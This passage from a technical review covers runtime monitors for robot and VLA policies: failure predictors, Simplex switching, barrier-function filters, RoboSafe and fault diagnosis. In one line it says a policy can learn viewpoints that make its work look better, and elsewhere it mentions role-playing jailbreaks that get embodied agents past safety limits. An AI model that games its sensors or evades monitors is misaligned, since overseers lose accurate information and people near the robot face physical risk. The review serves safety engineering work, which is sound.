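Labelling whole attempts introduces errors. If the robot works normally for 20 seconds and then drops a parcel, SAFE's training treats those 20 seconds as examples of failure. Ma and colleagues argue that this makes normal and failing behaviour harder to tell apart. Their method, FailureSpot, starts with rough labels calculated from the policy's plans, which are high, for example, when plans contradict one another. A person then marks the failure times in the few attempts where the monitor's predictions are least certain.

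The rough labels alone can be misleading. For π0, a monitor trained only on them had an AUROC of 0.30 on new tasks, well below chance. Training on the marked attempts alone gave 0.59, and combining the two gave 0.82. Repeated failed grasps would explain the poor result, since the rough labels give consistent plans low failure values.

Podolinsky and colleagues go further and train their monitor, VLA-TuG, only on the part of a failed attempt before the failure. They reason that a warning system has to recognize an attempt that is about to fail, and later activations show what one looks like after it has failed. In their tests on LIBERO-X, a larger set of simulated tasks, the other ways of labelling attempts reduced early detection. A vision-language model marked the time and type of each failure from video, for about one cent per failed attempt. The reference times therefore depend on that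 model's accuracy.

### How early the warnings come

A high AUROC does not guarantee an early warning. *SAFE* calculates AUROC from the highest score in the whole attempt, so a late peak counts as much as an early one. Failed attempts also tend to last longer, which favours methods that use running totals, such as Sentinel and the simpler version of SAFE.

Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VLA-Scope*, removed this advantage by comparing all attempts after the same number of actions, while every attempt was still running. They ran OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks with seven kinds of change, including a moved camera, different lighting and an altered instruction. Of the 1,400 attempts, 649 failed. Their monitor estimates the kind of change from the first image and instruction, then combines that estimate with the robot's commands and the average of OpenVLA's activations so far.

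The monitor's AUROC was 0.69 after 10 actions, 0.77 after 30 and 0.85 after 60. A version of SAFE that Zhu and colleagues retrained on the same data reached 0.73 after 30 actions and 0.81 after 60. The time limit was 220 actions, so a warning at action 60 could prevent up to 160 wasted actions, although the study did not mark when each failure began.

Early scores can also fluctuate. At action 60, 71% of the failures and 13% of the successes had scores above VLA-Scope's threshold, but 84% of the failures and 51% of the successes had crossed it at least once by then. A robot that stopped at the first alarm would have interrupted about half of its successful attempts. VLA-Scope calculates a risk score only if its first stage classifies the starting conditions as unfamiliar. That stage missed 216 of the changed attempts, and 45 of those later failed without receiving a score.

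Measuring warning time requires marked failure times. Agia and colleagues aim to detect failures as they happen and do not claim to predict them. In Ma and colleagues' simulated tests, the average alarm at the most accurate threshold came slightly before the average marked failure time, but these averages do not show how many individual failures had a useful warning.

Podolinsky and colleagues count alarms per attempt, but they count an alarm as early even if it comes at the moment of failure. In their simulations, VLA-TuG updates its score every 0.4 seconds, so an alarm one update before a failure would leave less than half a second to react. That may be enough time to stop an arm, but not for a person to take over. In one demonstration on a physical robot, the alarm paused the policy before the gripper could miss a toy mushroom, and correcting the arm's position then led to a successful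 grasp.

### Results on new tasks

A generalist robot will receive instructions that are new to its monitor. Podolinsky and colleagues measured the effect of such instructions on VLA-TuG by calculating the share of failures it detected before or as they happened, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%.

| Test | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.1% | 47.9% |
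| LIBERO-10, GR00T-N1.7 | 70.5% | 47.4% |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9% | 40.2% |
| LIBERO-X, an entirely new skill | 67.8% | 39.0% |
| Physical robot | 47.6% | 25.8% |

A monitor that immediately raised alarms on randomly chosen attempts would score 20% on this measure. On new tasks with a physical robot, VLA-TuG was therefore only slightly better than chance, though no other method tested did better.

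SAFE declined even more on LIBERO-10 with π0.5. Its version with memory, the better of the two on familiar tasks, fell from 75.5% on those tasks to 34.9% on new ones. In *SAFE* itself, the average AUROC of that version fell only from 0.82 to 0.77. The policies, some of the tasks and the measures all differed. AUROC gives credit for an alarm at any point in a failed attempt, so some of the correct alarms on new tasks may come too late.

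Ma and colleagues trained FailureSpot on three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on the other seven, using 500 simulated attempts for each of three policies. The AUROC for whole attempts fell from 0.86 on familiar tasks to 0.82 on new ones for π0, and from 0.91 to 0.83 for π0-FAST. For OpenVLA, it was about 0.50 on both, no better than chance. A version of FailureSpot with memory did only slightly better on OpenVLA, scoring 0.61 on familiar tasks and 0.56 on new ones. OpenVLA often fails by standing still, and it provides no overlapping plans for the rough labels.

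All of the VLA-Scope results are for tasks the monitor was not trained on, so they include no comparison with familiar tasks. But the seven kinds of change were the same in training and testing. The results therefore show that the monitor can recognize trouble from a moved camera in a new task, but not how it would respond to a kind of change missing from its training data.

### Results in simulation and on physical robots

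Good results in simulation can be a poor guide to performance on a physical robot. Seligmann and colleagues tested both Sentinel's consistency score and their own simpler one in simulation and on six physical tasks, with about 80 attempts per task for each of two VLAs. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect monitor and roughly equals the share of failed attempts for a random one. The averages were as follows:

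| Score and policy | Simulated tasks | Physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel's consistency score, X-VLA | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Sentinel's consistency score, π0.5 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| VLA-FAIL's consistency score, X-VLA | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| VLA-FAIL's consistency score, π0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The simulated and physical tasks differed and may have had different failure rates, so some of the change between columns may not be due to the move from simulation to a physical robot. Comparisons within each column are more reliable. With X-VLA, Sentinel scored slightly better than the other method in simulation but far worse on the physical robot, so anyone choosing between them from the simulated results would have picked the worse one for the physical robot.

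Some monitors perform better in the physical world than in simulation. Agia and colleagues had a mobile robot push a chair into place and recorded 10 successes and 10 failures. The consistency score caught 8 failures with one false alarm, and GPT-4o caught 9 with no false alarms. Together they caught all 10 with one false alarm. Agia and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did better than in simulation because real images are more like its training data. The test was very small. A monitor that misses a quarter of all failures would still catch 10 out of 10 about 6% of the time.

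In RoboMonitor's closed-loop tests, a robot system that used the monitor to decide when to continue or recover completed 39 of 40 simulated sorting tasks and 35 of 40 physical packing tasks, with no unnecessary recoveries observed. These counts reflect the combined performance of the controller, the recovery actions and the monitor, so they do not isolate the monitor's contribution.

None of these tests involved training a monitor in simulation, where failures would be easiest to obtain, and then using it on a physical robot. *SAFE* lists this transfer as an open question, along with transfer to a different robot body.

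### Monitoring from inside or outside the policy

The best argument for using a policy's activations is speed. They are available before the robot makes its next movements, while a camera may show a mistake only after it has happened. VLA-FAIL increased the time per planning step only from 136 to 139 milliseconds with X-VLA and from 77 to 78 milliseconds with π0.5. Activations can also distinguish between causes that look identical on video, as in Ahmed and colleagues' example of the gripper that closes too early.

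But a monitor that depends on activations can repeat the policy's errors, such as mistaking the middle shelf for the top one. It also needs access to the network, which a robot's manufacturer may not provide. An update to the policy can change what the activations mean, and although Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor retrains in about seven seconds, someone first has to record new attempts, including failures.

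A separate camera-based monitor avoids these problems. RoboMonitor needs only the task instruction and images, so it can check a learned policy, a conventional controller or a combination of the two. It could detect a parcel on the wrong shelf even if the policy's plans and activations looked normal. However, it can't detect a mistake until the mistake is visible, and an obstructed view can hide it.

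If a separate network uses the robot's own cameras, a camera fault affects both it and the policy. Many VLAs start from pretrained vision-language models, so a visual judge with similar training might misread the same scenes as the policy. A fully independent monitor would need its own sensors, computer and training data, and none of the systems described here has all three.

For now, the evidence favours using both kinds of monitor, as Sentinel does, because each catches failures that the other misses. However, using both also produces more false alarms. Seligmann and colleagues warn that a robot working around people cannot rely on failure predictions alone for safety, because neither their method nor the others they tested offer a formal safety guarantee.

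## Checking an action before it is carried out

A monitor placed between the policy and the motors can offer a stronger safety guarantee than a failure predictor, because it can block or change each command before the motors receive it. It checks whether the robot could still avoid harm after carrying out the command, regardless of whether the command helps to deliver the parcel.

### Switching to a fallback controller

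A common design for such checks is the Simplex architecture. An unverified main controller, such as a learned policy, normally drives the machine, and a monitor switches control to a simpler fallback controller when necessary. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the safety argument depends only on the monitor and the fallback. Engineers can therefore update the policy without redoing the argument.

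The monitor has to switch before the machine breaks a safety rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller could prevent the crash. They therefore define a safe set, which contains only the states from which the machine can keep obeying the rule indefinitely. The monitor must switch while the machine is still in that set.

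Suppose the office robot drives towards a stationary obstacle at 2 m/s, and its fallback is simply to brake. The brakes slow it by 2 m/s², and 0.2 seconds pass before they take effect. The robot then needs

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) = 2 × 0.2 + 4 / 4 = 1.4 m

When the robot is moving at its full speed of 2 m/s, the monitor must act while an obstacle is at least 1.4 m away. At 1 m/s, the minimum distance is 0.45 m. If the monitor checks ten times a second, it must also allow for the 0.2 m the robot covers between checks at full speed. Otherwise, an obstacle at 1.5 m would pass one check and be 1.3 m away at the next, which is too late.

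The ordinary version of Simplex needs advance proof that the fallback works throughout the safe set. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace this proof with a check during operation. For the office robot, each step would work as follows:

1. The policy proposes a command, such as driving forward for a tenth of a second.
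2. The fallback controller adds a plan for what comes next, such as braking to a standstill.
3. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If the robot avoids every obstacle and can safely stay where it ends up, the monitor stores the sequence and the robot carries out the first command.
4. If the sequence fails the check or the calculation takes too long, the robot carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed.

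Neither controller has to be reliable, because every command that reaches the motors belongs to a sequence that passed the check. The robot only needs a safe sequence at the start and an accurate model of its motion. Mehmood and colleagues illustrate the method with 15 simulated F-16 aircraft that had to cross a circle. When neural networks alone controlled the aircraft, two collided. With the monitor, all 15 crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet (about 460 m) apart.

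### Changing a command as little as possible

Switching can be abrupt. Hobbs and colleagues mention that a monitor that can only brake at full strength could wear down motors and make passengers uncomfortable. A safety filter instead leaves safe commands unchanged and tries to replace each unsafe one with the closest safe command.

Many filters use a control barrier function, which is a quantity h that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

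ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γ·h, where γ is a positive constant. The condition lets h decrease quickly when it is large but more slowly as it approaches zero. At zero, h cannot decrease at all, so the robot stays in the safe set.

For the office robot, let d be the distance to the obstacle that will remain after the 0.2-second delay, and v the robot's speed. Braking from v takes v²/4 metres, so a suitable function is

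h = d − v²/4

If a is the robot's acceleration, d changes at a rate of −v and v²/4 at a rate of v·a/2. With γ = 1 per second, the condition becomes

−v − v·a/2 + h ≥ 0

At 2 m/s, this simplifies to a ≤ h − 2:

| Distance to the obstacle now | h | What the filter allows at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 m | 2 | Constant speed or any braking |
| 2.4 m | 1 | Braking at 1 m/s² or harder |
| 1.4 m | 0 | Full braking, at 2 m/s² |

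If the policy commands constant speed when the obstacle is 2.4 m away, the filter changes the command to gentle braking. If the policy is already braking at 1.5 m/s², the filter leaves the command unchanged. The filter intervenes earlier but more gently than the Simplex switch. With γ = 4, the robot could hold its speed until the obstacle was 1.9 m away, but would then have to brake more sharply.

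### Rules about time

Some safety rules concern what happens over a period of time. Signal temporal logic, introduced in the first section, gives these rules a score called robustness. For an "always" rule, robustness is the smallest margin over the period, and a negative score means a violation.

To prevent a violation, the monitor can apply the rule to predicted readings before the robot moves. Suppose a planned path would put the robot 1.8, 1.1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9 m from a person at half-second intervals. For "always stay 0.5 m from people", the robustness is

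min(1.3, 0.6, 0.2, −0.1, 0.4) = −0.1

The monitor rejects this path. Another path, with distances of 1.8, 1.3, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.2 m, has a robustness of 0.3, so it would still satisfy the rule if every predicted distance were 0.3 m too high.

For a rule with a deadline, such as "slow to below 0.5 m/s within a second of someone coming within 1 m", the monitor takes the largest margin within the allowed time. If the robot's speeds during that second are 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 m/s, the margins are −0.7, −0.3 and 0.1. The largest, 0.1, is positive, so the robot has slowed in time.

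These calculations cover only the moments in the list, and a person walking at 1.4 m/s moves 0.7 m between two moments half a second apart. Hobbs and colleagues note the same weakness in simulated recovery paths, which could leave the safe set between two calculated points. Shorter intervals reduce the risk but require more computation.

### Auto GCAS, a system in service

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, entered service on F-16 fighter jets in autumn 2014. It follows the Simplex pattern, with a human pilot as the main controller. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. If that path meets the stored terrain profile plus a safety buffer, the system carries out the manoeuvre. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

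Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings and two radio calls from the instructor had no effect. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

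The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, or if a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

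To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers classed a recovery as nuisance-free if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the Arizona dive, the aircraft covered an average of at least 1,350 feet (410 m) every 1.5 seconds.

Auto GCAS uses a single manoeuvre, which makes the system easier to check in advance and requires little computation. Pilots also trusted the manoeuvre because it matched their training. A related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine manoeuvres. When a monitor has several manoeuvres available, it can wait until only one would still work, which reduces unnecessary interventions.

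### Tests with neural networks in control

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested the design with neural networks as the main controllers of an inverted pendulum and a small rover. In both machines, the network ran on the same chip as the monitor and fallback. A hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines, separated the network from the monitor and fallback, and only the safety side could command the motors.

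For the pendulum, the monitor combined the angles and speeds into an instability index. An index below 1 meant that the fallback could restore balance. The monitor switched to the fallback when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only after the index dropped below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching. It also switched to the fallback if the network's command arrived late. In one demonstration, a hard push destabilized the pendulum, and the fallback steadied it before the network resumed control.

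A strict guarantee would have required the monitor to check the predicted next state, because one bad command could make recovery impossible before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left this step out to save computing time. They argued that their estimate of the safe set was cautious enough, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

The rover followed a 20-metre course through a laboratory corridor. Its monitor used lidar distances to the front and sides to divide the surroundings into three zones. The monitor limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the inner zone, it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the lidar's update interval.

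The researchers then doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack. The network drove at up to 2 m/s, faster than in its training, and weaved towards the walls. The monitor limited the speed, and the rover finished the course without a safety stop.

These were individual demonstrations, so they do not provide a success rate. Nesti and colleagues also kept the side zones small, because wider ones would have caused many needless stops in the two-metre corridor. To compensate, they relied partly on the network's normal speed limit of 1 m/s. The simulated attack removed that limit, so the successful run is weak evidence that the side zones would prevent a collision at higher speeds.

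### Hazards that geometry does not capture

Suppose someone asks the office robot to heat soup in the kitchen microwave, and the soup is in a sealed jar. The robot can put the jar inside and press the button without coming near anyone or exceeding a speed limit, but steam could then burst the jar. To prevent this, a monitor needs information about the danger of heating sealed jars in microwaves.

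*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a monitor for this kind of hazard. It checks agents that use a vision-language model to choose household actions, such as picking up a fork or turning on a stove. A second vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes safety rules as short pieces of Python code, and an ordinary Python interpreter runs them before the agent acts.

Some rules depend on the present scene. The model lists the visible objects and their relevant properties, such as whether they are sharp. RoboSafe then searches a memory of earlier situations, each labelled safe or risky, for the three with the highest score:

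score = w × (0.6 × similarity of the action + 0.4 × similarity of the situation)

The weight w is larger for the less common label, so that the many safe cases do not outweigh the risky ones. The model uses the three cases as examples when it writes rules for the proposed action. For the soup, a rule might block "turn on the microwave" if the container inside is sealed.

Other rules depend on recent actions. At the start of a task, the model works out from the instruction which actions must happen in a particular order. A rule might require the agent to remove a fork before turning on the microwave, or to turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on. A rule can also require one action to follow another immediately. If the agent is about to break a rule, RoboSafe inserts the missing action and then resumes the original plan.

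The main tests used three types of agent, all based on GPT-4o, in a simulated home. They compared RoboSafe with several other monitors, including ThinkSafe, which uses a model to judge each action, and AgentSpec, which uses rules written by people. The averages were as follows:

| Monitor | Dangerous instructions carried out | Safe instructions completed | Long tasks planned safely |
|---|---|---|---|
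| None | 84.1% | 96.2% | 10.0% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% | 6.0% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% | 9.3% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% | 36.7% |

ThinkSafe was nearly as good as RoboSafe at stopping dangerous actions, but it also stopped most of the safe ones, while RoboSafe let the agents do most of their ordinary work. RoboSafe was much less successful with long tasks, where nearly two-thirds of the plans still failed to meet the safety requirements. When attackers used role-playing prompts to get around the agents' safety limits, the agents carried out 5.2% of the dangerous instructions with RoboSafe and 86.9% with no monitor.

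RoboSafe's memory started with eight examples from the same benchmark that supplied the test instructions, so the results may be worse for unfamiliar hazards. During use, RoboSafe adds a new rule to the memory only if the rule's code runs without errors, but a bad rule can also pass this check. The reported time of 0.15 seconds per action, compared with 0.13 with no monitor, seems too short to include a query to Gemini, so it probably covers only running finished rules.

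RoboSafe was tested on a physical robot arm with two dangerous tasks, swinging a knife and dropping a wooden block on a person, and it stopped both. Physical tests of such monitors are still uncommon. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) also lists one for SafeGate, which uses a mathematical solver to check a robot's plan before execution. The survey lists only simulations for LogicGuard, which applies temporal logic to an agent's plans, and for VLSA, which adds a layer of safety constraints to a VLA.

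### When the estimated state is wrong

All these methods assume that the monitor has a correct estimate of the machine's state and surroundings. Suppose the office robot's lidar overestimates the distance to a glass door by 0.4 m. The monitor brakes at an estimated 1.4 m, when the door is only 1 m away. The robot covers 0.4 m during the delay and has 0.6 m left for braking, so it hits the door at

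√(2² − 2 × 2 × 0.6) ≈ 1.3 m/s

The barrier function would fail in the same way, because it uses the same distance. RoboSafe cannot block the microwave action if its vision-language model does not recognize that the jar is sealed. The model of the robot's motion also has to be right. If a wet floor halves the robot's deceleration to 1 m/s², the robot needs 2.4 m to stop, however accurate its lidar is.

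A monitor can allow for errors by assuming the worst case. If the lidar might be wrong by up to 0.4 m, a monitor that must act at 1.4 m should act when the estimated distance is 1.8 m. This restores the guarantee only if the error never exceeds 0.4 m, and larger allowances cause more needless stops.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend Simplex for machines that use large general-purpose networks, but warn that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions also affect the description of the world that the checks depend on. They propose that perception software report "unknown" when it lacks good evidence, so the monitor can respond to the uncertainty. The paper is a research agenda and does not test this proposal.

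*Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a literature review by Barak Or (2026), describes what happens when several checks rely on the same bad information. In its main example, a warehouse robot travels at 1.2 m/s and needs 0.95 m to stop, including a safety margin. Something blocks the robot's view, so its sensors can confirm only 0.8 m of free space, but an outdated map shows the aisle as clear. A language filter accepts the instruction to fetch a pallet because it is harmless, and the motor controller accepts the speed because it relies on the map. The robot drives on with no sign of trouble, which is why Or calls this a silent failure.

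Or's review covers eleven lines of research and claims that none provides a complete check between an opaque model and physical motion. Safety filters and Simplex monitors rely on a valid state estimate. Methods that detect unfamiliar data can indicate that the estimate is doubtful, but not which action would be safe. A filter may also be unable to evaluate the output of a vision-language-action (VLA) model if that output is a list of waypoints or an internal code instead of a motor command. The review therefore proposes combining checks on the instruction, the state estimate, the physics, the timing, the site's rules and the fallback, and recording each decision.

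The claim is plausible because each method was designed for a narrower problem. But the ratings behind it are Or's own interpretation of selected papers, and the review, which Or wrote as chief executive of the company STATE16, proposes the combined check without testing it. Auto GCAS shows that some of the combination is already practical, because it checks its own subsystems, respects operating conditions, has a fixed fallback and records every activation. Its task is much easier than a household robot's, though, because the aircraft is well understood, the terrain data is stored and there is only one kind of accident to prevent.

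### Choosing a safe response

The office robot can usually stop safely in an empty corridor. For other machines, stopping may be dangerous or impossible. Hobbs and colleagues and Mehmood and colleagues suggest several alternatives:

| Machine | Problem with stopping | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Drone in flight | It falls if its motors stop, and hovering drains the battery | Fly to the nearest emergency landing place |
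| Fixed-wing aircraft | It needs forward speed to stay in the air | Circle in clear airspace |
| Car on a motorway | Traffic behind may hit it | Steer to the side of the road, then stop |
| Spacecraft near another | It keeps moving along its orbit | Move to an orbit that avoids the other craft |

These fallbacks need more information than braking does. Pulling over requires checking that the space beside the car is clear, and landing a drone requires finding a place where it can land. If a failed camera caused the alarm, the fallback may need the images that are missing. The right response also depends on what has happened. Pulling over was the wrong response for the Cruise car, for example, because a pedestrian was underneath it.

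A fallback may also be safe only for a while. Mehmood and colleagues call a sequence of commands permanently safe if the machine can repeat the last command forever without breaking a safety rule. A parked robot can meet this condition, but a circling aircraft eventually runs out of fuel, so its fallback mainly gives a person time to intervene.

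## How a system's own actions change its sensor readings

These checks depend on a state estimate, which can also be wrong because the machine's own actions change its sensor readings. Sensor influence is any such effect, intended or not. A robot changes the data its monitor receives whenever it turns a corner or raises its arm, even if its policy has not learned to produce good readings.

### Movement determines what the sensors can see

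Suppose the office robot's camera is 1.3 m above the floor, at the centre of a body that is 1 m tall and extends 0.3 m to each side. The line of sight past the edge of the body drops 0.3 m for every 0.3 m it travels outwards, so it meets the floor 1.3 m from the centre. The body therefore hides a strip of floor 1 m wide on each side. The camera cannot see an object half a metre from the robot's side if the object is shorter than 0.5 m. Raising the camera to 1.6 m would halve the width of the strip.

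The arm also blocks part of the view. The width it hides is

hidden width = arm width × distance to the object / distance to the arm

An arm 10 cm wide and 0.5 m from the camera hides a strip 40 cm wide at 2 m from the camera, enough to hide most of a person. In the Cruise crash, the car's body similarly hid most of the pedestrian from its lidar.

Turning can have the same effect. A camera with a 90-degree field of view covers 45 degrees to each side. If someone is standing 30 degrees to the left and the robot turns 20 degrees to the right, that person is now 50 degrees to the left and out of view. A monitor that counts visible people would then report an empty corridor and might let the robot speed up.

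The monitor can avoid this mistake by remembering the person, but its information soon goes out of date. Someone who walks at 1.4 m/s could be anywhere within 2.8 m of their last known position after two seconds. The monitor must then either slow the robot throughout that area or have it turn back to look. (A policy can also learn to prefer viewpoints that make its work look better, which the next section covers.)

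### Signals that the machine produces itself

A machine's own movements can produce signals that resemble the events its monitor should detect. Suppose the office robot's gripper snaps shut with a jolt of 9 m/s², above the collision threshold of 8 m/s² in the earlier example. The monitor could ignore the accelerometer for 0.2 seconds after each command to close the gripper. With 500 grasps a day, the robot would lose this form of collision detection for a total of 100 seconds, always while its hand is close to something. Subtracting the usual jolt from the readings would shorten this gap, but only if the jolt is similar each time.

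A signal of this kind probably destroyed NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999 and never made contact again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a board to investigate. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that a false touchdown signal probably caused the descent engines to shut down too early.

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and set a flag for that leg after two touchdown readings in a row. A single flag was enough to stop the engines, because the lander could tip over if they ran for more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown. To prevent an early shutdown, the software did not act on the flags until the radar measured an altitude of 40 m.

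However, the legs unfolded much earlier, at about 1,500 m, and the movement could briefly trigger the sensors. In JPL's account, the average length of these false signals in tests ranged from 5 to 33 milliseconds. Any signal of at least 20 milliseconds was certain to cover two readings and set the flag, which the software never cleared.

| Time after entering the atmosphere | Event | Sensor reading | Stored flag |
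|---|---|---|---|
| 4 min 13 s | Legs finish unfolding | Briefly "touchdown" | Touchdown |
| The next minute | Lander descends | "No touchdown" | Touchdown |
| 5 min 16 s | Lander reaches 40 m | "No touchdown" | Touchdown, so the engines stop |

The software did check for faulty sensors at 40 m, but it looked only for a sensor that was still reporting touchdown. By then the sensors were working correctly, so they passed. The lander was descending at about 13 m/s. Without its engines, it would have hit the ground at

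√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 m/s

where 3.7 m/s² is the gravity on Mars. The planned landing speed was 2.4 m/s.

Engineers knew that the legs produced false signals, and the software was supposed to ignore them. But the written requirement did not describe the signals, and the programmers did not account for them properly. According to a reviewer quoted by Spaceflight Now, a full-scale test of the landing gear missed the problem because the sensors were wrongly wired and produced no signals. Before the landing, a JPL team had listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing left the team unconcerned.

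Requiring more readings in a row would have been a poor solution because it would have left almost no time to stop the engines. To rule out a 33-millisecond signal, the software would have needed five readings, which take 40 to 50 milliseconds after touchdown. The software for the next lander instead included one extra line, which cleared the flag before each new reading.

The cause is only probable because the lander sent no data during its descent. Communications stopped as planned before it entered the atmosphere, and nobody could restore them. The evidence comes from ground tests of the legs. Casani (2000), who chaired the board, reported in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* that most of the false signals in those tests lasted long enough to set the flag. Casani considered it almost certain that at least one leg had set it. Even if each leg had only a 50% chance of doing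 so, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the three did would be 87.5%.

These tests show what would have happened if the lander had reached 40 m in working order, but not whether it did. The board listed six other plausible causes, including loss of control and a heat shield damaged by a micrometeoroid. It had little doubt about the early shutdown but had no flight data to confirm it.

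### Feedback can hide a fault

A controller that corrects errors can also remove the evidence of a fault. Noom, Soloviev and colleagues (2024) warn in *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* that a faulty system under feedback control may still produce normal data.

For example, suppose the office robot must hold a parcel with a force of 10 newtons. The grip force y depends on the motor current u:

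y = g·u

The gain g is the force that each ampere produces. When the gripper is healthy, g is 2, so the controller supplies 5 amperes. If a worn gear reduces g to 1.6, the force drops to 8 newtons. A simple controller might respond by adjusting the current after each reading:

new u = old u + 0.25 × (10 − y)

The current rises to 5.5 amperes, then 5.8, and settles at 6.25, which brings the force back to 10 newtons. Each adjustment removes 40% of the remaining error, so after six adjustments the force is within 0.1 newtons of its target. At 100 adjustments a second, this takes 0.06 seconds. If the gear wears out over several months, the force may never drop noticeably.

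A monitor that reads only the force would therefore miss the fault. One that also reads the current could detect it, because a healthy gripper would produce 12.5 newtons from 6.25 amperes. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (Xu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) represents motor faults similarly, by multiplying each command by a factor that is 1 for a healthy motor and lower for a faulty one. For this gripper, the factor is 0.8.

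Suppose instead that the gripper works properly but its force sensor reads 1 newton too high. The controller reduces the current until the reading matches the 10-newton target, which leaves the true force at 9 newtons. Comparing the reading with the target would not detect the error. The current falls from 5 amperes to 4.5, but a monitor could not tell from this change alone whether the sensor is wrong or the gripper has become more efficient.

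Two faults can cancel each other out in the data. If g falls to 1.8 while the sensor reads 1 newton too high, a current of 5 amperes produces a true force of 9 newtons and a reading of 10. Both the current and the reading are normal, but the grip is 10% too weak.

### Active fault diagnosis

A monitor may be able to expose such a fault by changing the command slightly and measuring the response. *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (Khandelwal, Weiland and Khalate, 2017) distinguishes passive fault diagnosis, which uses data from routine operation, from active fault diagnosis, which adds a test signal. The signal should usually disturb the system's useful output as little as possible.

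In the last example, the monitor could pause the controller's corrections and raise the current from 5 to 6 amperes. A healthy gripper would give a reading of 12 newtons, but the faulty one would give 1.8 × 6 + 1 = 11.8. Sensor noise makes such a small difference hard to detect. Noom and colleagues use a formula that limits the chance of choosing the wrong explanation. For two equally likely explanations with the same amount of noise, it becomes

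chance of error ≤ 0.5 × e^(−d)

For a single reading, d is the squared difference between the two predictions, divided by 8 times the squared standard deviation of the noise. Without the test, both predictions are 10 newtons, so d is zero and the monitor can only guess. With the test and noise of 0.5 newtons, each reading contributes

d = 0.2² / (8 × 0.5²) = 0.02

After 100 independent readings, d is 2 and the chance of error is at most 6.8%. Raising the current by 2 amperes instead of 1 would double the difference between the predictions, so 25 readings would give the same limit. A larger increase therefore makes the test faster but squeezes the parcel harder.

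Noom and colleagues' method chooses the test input that minimizes this limit on the error and updates it after each new reading. They tested the method on a simulated system with feedback control and five possible models that differed only slightly. Reliable diagnosis was impossible without an added input, but with one, the method identified the correct model with a probability close to 1 after 400 time steps.

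The two command values were normally 3 and 5, and the test signal could move them by a combined distance of at most 0.05. The signal disturbed the system slightly, but its outputs still roughly followed their targets. This was a single demonstration in which the true model was one of the five candidates, but a real fault might match none of them.

Choosing each input based on the latest data can also save time. In another simulation, which had no feedback control, this method took a median of 78 measurements to reach a decision, compared with 119 for a test sequence fixed in advance.

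*Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (Daniels, Teutsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need a list of possible faults. It starts with a range for each number in the system's model and rules out values that don't fit the data. The controller then chooses commands that make the system follow its target and also narrow the remaining possibilities. As the uncertainty shrinks, the controller puts less weight on testing for faults.

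They compared this method with a passive one in 120 simulated runs. Each run began with a mild fault that changed one number in the model by 1%, and a severe fault followed ten time steps later.

| Fault | Measure | Passive diagnosis | Active diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Runs in which it was detected | 84.2% | 99.2% |
| Mild | Average time to detection | 5.92 steps | 3.92 steps |
| Severe | Runs in which it was detected | 100% | 100% |
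| Severe | Average time to detection | 1.03 steps | 1.33 steps |

The active method was better at detecting the mild fault but slightly slower with the severe one, which disturbed the system enough for the passive method to detect it. The average detection times include only runs in which the method detected the fault, so they understate the passive method's disadvantage with the mild fault.

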